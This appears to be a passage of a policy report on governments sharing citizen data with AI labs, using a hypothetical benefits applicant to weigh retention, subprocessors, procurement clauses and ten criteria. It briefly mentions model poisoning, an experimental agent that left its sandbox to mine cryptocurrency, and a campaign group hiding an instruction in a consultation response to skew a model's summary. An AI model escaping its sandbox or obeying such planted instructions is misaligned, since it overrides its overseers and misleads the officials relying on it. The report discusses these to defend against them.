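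The office also becomes responsible for all the security work that a lab or cloud company would otherwise do. If it ran its model with SGLang, it could have the same flaw as NEAR AI, and its own staff would have to learn of the flaw and install the fix. Attackers may also tamper with the model, which could then misstate Dana's income without leaking anything. Nvidia fixed a serious flaw in its NemoClaw software after a demonstration of model poisoning. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* recommends the same login checks, network separation and monitoring for model servers as for other sensitive systems.

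GAO's audits suggest that many agencies would struggle to self-host securely. Self-hosting removes several companies from the chain that handles the data, but if an agency doesn't already run secure servers well, it may just move Dana's file from a well-guarded lab to a badly guarded government computer.

### What each arrangement leaves exposed

An agency can combine most of these arrangements, for example by removing names before it sends a file to a government-only cloud.

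| Arrangement | Who or what can still read Dana's file | Main remaining risks | Cost in capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names removed | The lab and its suppliers, without her name | Re-identification, missed details, theft of the list of labels | Small, unless the task needs the missing details |
| Zero retention with monitoring | The provider's systems during processing, and the scanning software | A break-in during processing, poorly protected agency storage and keys | Same models, but some features aren't covered |
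| Customer-held keys | The lab's systems whenever they process or unlock it | A break-in to the running service | Very small; a few features don't work |
| Government-only cloud | The cloud company's systems and possibly its vetted staff | Stolen logins, insiders, flaws in shared software | New models may arrive late |
| Confidential computing | The software inside the protected memory | Flaws in that software, physical attacks, careless checking | Small in principle, but OpenAI's version is still in a closed test |
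| Open-weight model on government machines | The agency's own staff and contractors | The agency's own security failures, a tampered model | 65% against 85% on Amazon's coding test for Ergo; perhaps less on simple paperwork |

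## What should a government require before it entrusts citizen data to a lab?

After choosing a technical arrangement, an agency must still decide which records to send through it and what the provider must promise and prove first. Governments have published a good deal of guidance on this, but much of it appeared before the worst failures of 2026 became public.

### What official guidance already asks

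Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-IE) published guidelines and a risk assessment for public bodies on June 30, 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI guidelines set out for public sector adoption* (2026). Both support adopting AI. The guidelines, *Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026), are advisory and consist mostly of questions. The questions cover whether the agency uses only the data it needs, who the vendor's subprocessors are, how quickly the vendor reports incidents, whom each side should call, and whether suppliers have confirmed in writing that they deleted everything at the end.

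The guidelines also give two examples. In one, a department of 500 people gives its staff a browser-based assistant but forbids them to submit case files or personal data. In the other, a larger department builds a chatbot for public enquiries on an open-source model in a private cloud, and also excludes live case files. Neither example helps much with Dana Reyes's office, where the whole purpose is to read case files.

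The case studies in NCSC-IE's *NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026) include Microsoft's Tay chatbot from 2016, Zillow's failed house-pricing model and an experimental agent that left its sandbox to mine cryptocurrency. They include none of the breaches at OpenAI, Anthropic or their suppliers, although the Mixpanel and Mercor breaches were already public. The Irish guidance calls for notification timelines but doesn't suggest a number of hours. It recommends a monthly check that the opt-out from training is still on, which tests the setting but not what the provider does with the data. It warns that one compromised supplier could disrupt several public services at once, but sets no limit on how many may share a supplier.

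The American terms are more specific because they are part of a contract. GSA's clause on language models took effect on October 19, 2026. It applies when an agency buys a product in which a language model is a material feature and government data goes into the model or comes out of it. According to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, the contractor generally has to keep the data on agreed premises or FedRAMP-authorised services and separate it from other customers' data. The contractor can't train models on the data without permission. It also can't sell the data or use it for advertising, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs* (2026).

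The Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) lists the clause's deadlines for contractors. They must report a security incident within 72 hours of discovering it, then send daily updates until it is resolved. They must also preserve evidence for 90 days and give 30 days' notice before adding or replacing a model.

These terms would have helped with some of the recent failures, but they leave three large gaps. First, the clock starts only when the contractor discovers the incident, and the hosts where Dragos found thieves had discovered nothing. Second, the incident must affect the model used in the contract and potentially government data, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), so the theft of officials' account details from Mixpanel probably wouldn't count. Third, the clause exempts models that a contractor uses only in its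 own back office, even if they incidentally process government data. A company like Conduent might therefore use a model to help sort applicants' mail without the clause applying, although its other duties to protect the data would remain.

No procurement clause covers an intrusion like the one at the Medicare portal, because the agency had bought nothing.

British guidance is spread over several documents. DWP, the benefits department, also applies its *Artificial Intelligence Security Policy* to its suppliers, and some of the policy's rules are mandatory. The Crown Commercial Service's *AI Buyers Guidance* covers data assessments, avoiding dependence on one vendor, security testing and the end of a system's life. The Cabinet Office's *PPN 017 Improving transparency of AI use in procurement* tells buyers to stop suppliers from training AI on confidential government information. The UK Government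 (2025) published its general playbook in February 2025, and DWP last updated its policy on April 9, 2026, so neither document could draw on the intrusions that labs began to disclose in July 2026.

NCSC-NZ's *Opportunities for AI in Cyber Defence*, which Australia's cyber security centre helped to write, recommends strong basic security and human oversight. The advice is sound, but it covers defending networks with AI. A benefits office buying a document reader needs more specific guidance, which the taskforce Australia set up after the Medicare intrusion may provide.

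### Ten criteria

The criteria below combine this guidance with evidence from the failures. The first two determine whether a dataset should go to a lab at all. An agency shouldn't average the others into a score, because a well-rehearsed plan for leaving a lab doesn't make up for an unknown company reading the files.

| Criterion | Evidence that would satisfy it | What would count as failing | Where it comes from |
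|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Need for the data | A written reason for each type of record, and a test showing that a model on the agency's own machines won't do | Staff send whole files because it is easier | NCSC-IE; the test is inferred |
| 2. Sensitivity matched to the attacker | An outside assessment of the systems that hold prompts, against the attackers likely to want this data | The evidence covers only model weights, or only weaker attackers | Inferred |
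| 3. Full list of subprocessors | The name and location of every company that can read the data, with notice of changes | Software that picks the cheapest host for each request | NCSC-IE and the GSA clause in part; the full chain is inferred |
| 4. Retention checked with canary tokens | A written period for every feature, and regular tests with invented applicants | Someone uses a token after the deletion date and the provider can't explain it | Retention terms from NCSC-IE; the test is inferred |
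| 5. Notification to a staffed contact | A first warning within 24 hours and details within 72, with regular drills | The clock starts after the provider's investigation, or nobody answers the drill | 72 hours from the GSA clause, named contacts from NCSC-IE; the rest is inferred |
| 6. Audit and log access | A record of each time a person at the provider opened the agency's data | The provider offers only a certificate or a summary | NCSC-IE and GSA's drafts |
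| 7. Incident history | Dated accounts of past incidents, with corrections and proof of repair | The same failure happens twice, or outsiders keep having to reveal incidents | Inferred |
| 8. Jurisdiction | A list of the governments that could demand the data, and what the provider could give them in readable form | A foreign court could get records that the agency considers too sensitive to share | NCSC-IE on data location; the GSA clause on foreign demands |
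| 9. Tested exit | A day's real work on the backup, a successful export and a record of deletion | The plan exists only on paper | Export and deletion from the GSA clause; the rehearsal is inferred |
| 10. Limit on sharing a provider | A central count of the records each provider can reach, and a ceiling | Nobody knows how many agencies use the provider | Inferred |

### Deciding what to send

The office should first ask whether the task requires the data, because a provider can't lose data it never received. It should also ask whether the task requires a lab. If a small model on the office's own machines misreads three of 300 old pay stubs and a lab's model misreads two, the difference is too small to justify sending the files out.

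The second criterion uses RAND's security levels only as a list of attackers, because the levels don't measure how well a lab protects records. The agency should decide who would want the data and then ask whether the provider has evidence that it can stop those attackers. Anthropic claims to protect its model weights from criminals but not from the most capable states, and no lab has published better evidence for the systems that hold customers' prompts. A lab's defences may therefore be good enough for data that interests criminals, but the agency has little basis for trusting them with data that a major intelligence service would prioritise.

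### Knowing who holds the data

The agency needs the full list of subprocessors because Dragos found thefts at hosts that many customers would not have known they were using. The list should start with the company that makes the caseworker's software, not with the lab.

A list of names is not enough if a company on it publishes tampered software. The malicious versions of LiteLLM had nearly 47,000 downloads in the roughly 40 minutes they were available, according to VentureBeat. The malicious TanStack packages carried valid proof of origin because the attackers had hijacked the real publishing process. VentureBeat suggests asking each vendor when it last tested the security of its publishing process and what the test covered. A vendor that can't give a date probably hasn't run such a test.

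An agency can use canary tokens to test a retention promise, but it has to plant many of them. Suppose thieves copy 5% of the agency's prompts and use one in five of the tokens they find. Each token then has a 1% chance of raising an alarm (0.05 × 0.2). A hundred tokens would reveal the theft about 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and 300 would reveal it about 95% of the time. The agency should send some every day, because the thieves at one host copied everything during a few short periods and would have missed a single batch sent at another time.

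If the provider promised to delete prompts after 30 days and in June somebody uses a token from March, a copy has survived, but a thief, rather than the provider, may have kept it. An alarm is therefore a reason to question the provider, but if no alarm goes off, that doesn't prove the provider is safe.

### Hearing about failures

A 72-hour deadline is reasonable for a full report but too slow for a first warning, since the thieves Dragos watched tried some stolen keys within hours. The provider should therefore send a short warning within 24 hours, as listed in the table, even if it knows very little. The deadline should cover suspected incidents as well as confirmed ones, as the first draft of GSA's clause did. Otherwise a provider can delay the notice by continuing to investigate.

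A deadline also doesn't speed up detection. OpenAI may have taken 54 days to find the Medicare intrusion, so a 72-hour rule would have moved its notice from day 83 only to about day 57. The agency should ask how long the provider took to detect its past incidents.

The contact should be a person with a deputy, because a warning sent to an unattended mailbox may go unread. The provider could send a test alert on a Saturday night twice a year, and both sides could time the response.

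The first draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) also had a good rule on access logs. It would have required contractors to log and justify each time a person looked at government data, and to let the government see the log. An agency could then notice if a reviewer had opened 300 case files in an afternoon.

The agency's own logs can become a risk. In its example of the browser-based assistant, NCSC-IE recommends logging the full text of prompts and answers, which is fairly safe because staff are not allowed to submit case files. In Dana's office, the same logs would create another store of diagnoses. The office could instead log the caseworker's name, the time and the file's reference number, which an investigator could use to look up the file in the case system.

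A government can learn more about a provider from how it behaved after each past incident than from how many incidents it had. Anthropic was candid when it published a correction to its own account of its models' intrusions, but it leaked the source code of Claude Code twice in much the same way, which suggests it didn't properly fix the cause the first time. OpenAI's quick disclosure of its stolen credentials counts in its favour, but it also stayed silent about Medicare for a month. A provider with no known incidents should still have to show how it looks for intrusions and what it has found.

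### Jurisdiction, exit and sharing

The GSA clause directs contractors to use, as much as they can, systems that are developed and run in the United States and protected against foreign demands for government data. A European government that adopted the same rule would have to rate OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lower, because the CLOUD Act lets American courts demand data these companies hold in Europe. This makes it harder for American officials to dismiss European worries as exaggerated. The risk from a foreign warrant depends on the records, and is small for routine correspondence.

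The GSA clause requires contractors to support exports in standard formats. When the contract ends, they must delete backups, search indexes and any model weights trained on government data, and document the deletion. If a lab retires a model, the contractor has five business days after learning of it to tell the agency, and an outage gives no notice. The office should therefore rehearse switching to a replacement until it can do so in a day, and should keep enough staff to read files by hand until then.

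A limit on how much agencies can share one provider should be based on the number of records exposed rather than the number of agencies. Ten offices that each leave 8,000 files in a provider's 30-day log expose 80,000 files, while one office that connects a database of 500,000 files exposes more than six times as many. The limit should be lower if the agencies' records cover the same people, because a thief could combine them. Only a central body can set this limit, since no single office knows what the others have sent.

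### Applying the criteria to three datasets

| | Published consultation responses | Benefits case files | National health or genetic database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a lab need the data? | Yes, but only the published version | Sometimes, and seldom the whole file | Rarely |
| Who might attack? | Campaigners who want to distort the summary | Criminals, insiders and the occasional spy | Leading intelligence services, as well as criminals |
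| Which copies may the provider keep? | Any | None, or only in the agency's own storage | It should not receive any |
| What would a leak do? | Reveal nothing new | Harm applicants for years | Harm patients and possibly their relatives for life |
| Decision | Yes | Yes, with conditions | No |
| Deciding criterion | Need for the data | Full list of subprocessors | Sensitivity matched to the attacker |

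The office doesn't need zero retention or a special cloud for the consultation responses, because it can send only what it has already published, without the email addresses and unpublished remarks in the original submissions. The main worry is integrity. Anybody can answer a consultation, so a campaign group could hide an instruction in its response for the model to report that most people agreed with the group. Someone should read a random sample of the responses and compare it with the summary.

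The benefits files are the hardest of the three. The most likely attackers are criminals, who have taken prompts in bulk from smaller hosts but have not been shown to do so from a frontier lab under a direct contract. It could therefore be acceptable to send a pay stub to a lab or a large cloud company under a direct contract, but not for the caseworker's software to send it to an inference marketplace.

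The conditions matter as much as the approval. The office should start with income checks, which don't need the doctor's letter, and should send files one at a time instead of connecting the model to the case system. It should use zero data retention or storage that it controls. Files about people whom a foreign intelligence service might seek, such as the families of defence staff, should stay on the government's own machines. Dana's file could well be one of them, since her sister works at a defence ministry, but the office can apply the rule only if it knows about such relatives.

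This is more permissive than the Irish examples, which keep case files out of both systems. But NCSC-IE offers those examples as illustrations, and its ban on case files applies to an assistant that staff use for many kinds of work. A tool that only reads pay stubs, under a contract written for that purpose, is easier to control.

A national health or genetic database fails the second criterion. A foreign intelligence service could use it to identify officials' illnesses, find relatives or check the identity of an undercover agent, and the data would remain useful for decades. No lab has shown that its systems for customer data could stop a determined operation by a major state. The database would still fail the criterion under a longer contract or a better notification deadline.

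A health ministry can still benefit from a frontier model. Its researchers could give Claude the column headings and a hundred invented patients, ask it to write the analysis program, and run that program on the real records inside the ministry. They should check the program for mistakes before running it. The lab would see the researchers' question but no patient's data. This method doesn't help a doctor who wants one letter summarised, but the doctor could treat the letter much like a benefits file.

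The ministry's own systems might not keep out a major state either, as the theft from the Office of Personnel Management suggests. But that weakness is a reason to protect the database better, and it does little to justify making another copy.

### The case for faster adoption

Delay also harms people, though breach reports don't record that harm. If a model saves 15 minutes on each file in an office that handles 400 files a day, it saves 100 staff hours a day, or the work of about 13 people. An applicant who gets a decision a month earlier may avoid an eviction that back pay would not reverse.

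Supporters of adoption can also point out that officials will use AI tools without waiting for approval. In the survey for the NCSC-IE risk assessment, 11 of the 12 respondents were concerned about staff using AI tools without permission. This is weak evidence, because only 12 of the 77 people who received the survey answered it, and they reported concern rather than measured use. But half of the respondents said their organisation gave cloud-based language models to only some of its staff, and it would be surprising if none of the other staff had tried a personal account. The government's existing systems have also lost millions of records with no AI lab involved.

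These are good arguments for approving some tools quickly, but not for sending every dataset to a lab. The time saved depends on how long staff spend checking the answers. Edwards cites the Roosevelt Institute, which found that federal workers often have to correct AI's mistakes on top of their normal duties. If checking takes ten of the 15 minutes, the office saves 33 hours a day instead of 100. An approved tool reduces unsupervised use only if staff switch to it. A weak government system is a reason to use a lab only if the lab's copy of the data replaces a less secure one.

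### The case for refusal

Nobody can replace a leaked genome the way a bank replaces a stolen card. Leaked genetic data also reveals something about relatives who never gave a sample, including children not yet born. A government that waits can still hand over the data next year, when it may have better evidence about the labs, but it can't undo a leak. The case for waiting holds even if the chance of a breach is small, because the harm lasts so long and falls on people who had no choice about the provider.

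Edwards adds that private companies are not held to the same standards as federal agencies under the Privacy Act, which governs records about individuals, and the Freedom of Information Act. A contract can impose some of the same duties on a lab, but usually only the government can enforce it. Because Dana didn't sign the contract, she can't sue if the lab misses a notification deadline.

For the health or genetic database, this case is stronger than the case for adoption, especially because researchers can get much of the benefit without sending any records. It is much weaker for consultation responses, where a leak would reveal nothing. For benefits files, refusal would protect Dana from a breach at the lab, but her file would still be in the state's system and with its contractors, and she would wait longer for a decision. A government that refuses should also say what would change its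 mind. For the database, that might be an independent assessment showing that a lab's customer systems could resist a leading intelligence service.

### Can one government get these terms?

The GSA clause is the best test so far, because the US federal government is a very large customer and GSA had to negotiate in public. GSA published a first draft in March 2026, a revised draft in June after companies objected, and the final clause in September after they objected again. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the second round drew more than 75 comments. The table compares the March draft with the final clause, as Mondaq, MeriTalk and FedScoop describe them.

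| Term | March draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign AI | No components that non-US companies make or control | Contractors maximise their use of American systems |
| Incidents to report within 72 hours | Any confirmed or suspected incident | Incidents that affect the contract's model and may affect government data |
| Logs and metadata | Generally count as government data | Fall outside the definition of the model's output |
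| Suspending the model | Until the contractor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Training on government data | Forbidden without written permission | Forbidden unless the contract allows it |
| Conflict with the company's own terms | The GSA clause wins | The GSA clause wins |

GSA kept most of the protections for citizens' files and strengthened its right to suspend a model. Its concessions mainly narrowed the clause's scope. Some were sensible, since the ban on foreign components would have been very hard to follow. The narrower rule on incidents is a loss, because it removes warnings about breaches close to the data but not yet known to have reached it. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* reports that by June GSA had also dropped its demand for a licence to use the AI for any lawful government purpose.

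Companies may still decline to sell on these terms, or may accept terms they can't meet. Mondaq's *The General Services Administration's LLM Rewrite Shifts The Problem To Implementation* (2026) warned that the June draft might impose duties that AI systems, or their makers' standard terms, couldn't satisfy. PSC (2026), a council of government contractors, said some duties on developers of open-weight models were unworkable and asked GSA to phase them in. GSA's final clause exempts fully open models from the rules on foreign control, but not models whose developers publish only the weights.

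The penalties are also weak. FedScoop reports that when an agency ends a contract because the contractor broke it, the contractor pays at most 25% of the order's value towards the cost of removing the system. If that applied to an order under Google's 47-cent deal, an agency could recover at most about 12 cents. An agency that wants an enforceable promise should base the penalty on the harm a breach would cause, and be prepared to pay more for the service.

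A single state office has almost no power to change a lab's terms, and a country the size of Ireland has little more, but both can use the bargaining power of others. State governments can already buy through OpenAI's federal agreement, which includes GSA's terms. Smaller countries could copy those terms or negotiate together, because a lab can offer a feature it has built for one government to 20 others at little extra cost.

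In Britain, the Cabinet Office's *PPN 025 Protecting the UK’s national security through public procurement* assigns officials called sector leads to coordinate purchases across government, and calls for a "more interventionist, market-shaping approach". It dates from June 2026 and covers AI, according to Tussell's *PPN 025 explained*.

Joint buying could make the tenth criterion harder to meet if every department ends up with the same lab. The departments should negotiate one set of terms, offer it to several providers and divide their orders among those that accept. If none accepts, an office can still send less data, plant canary tokens, staff its mailbox and rehearse its exit without a lab's consent.
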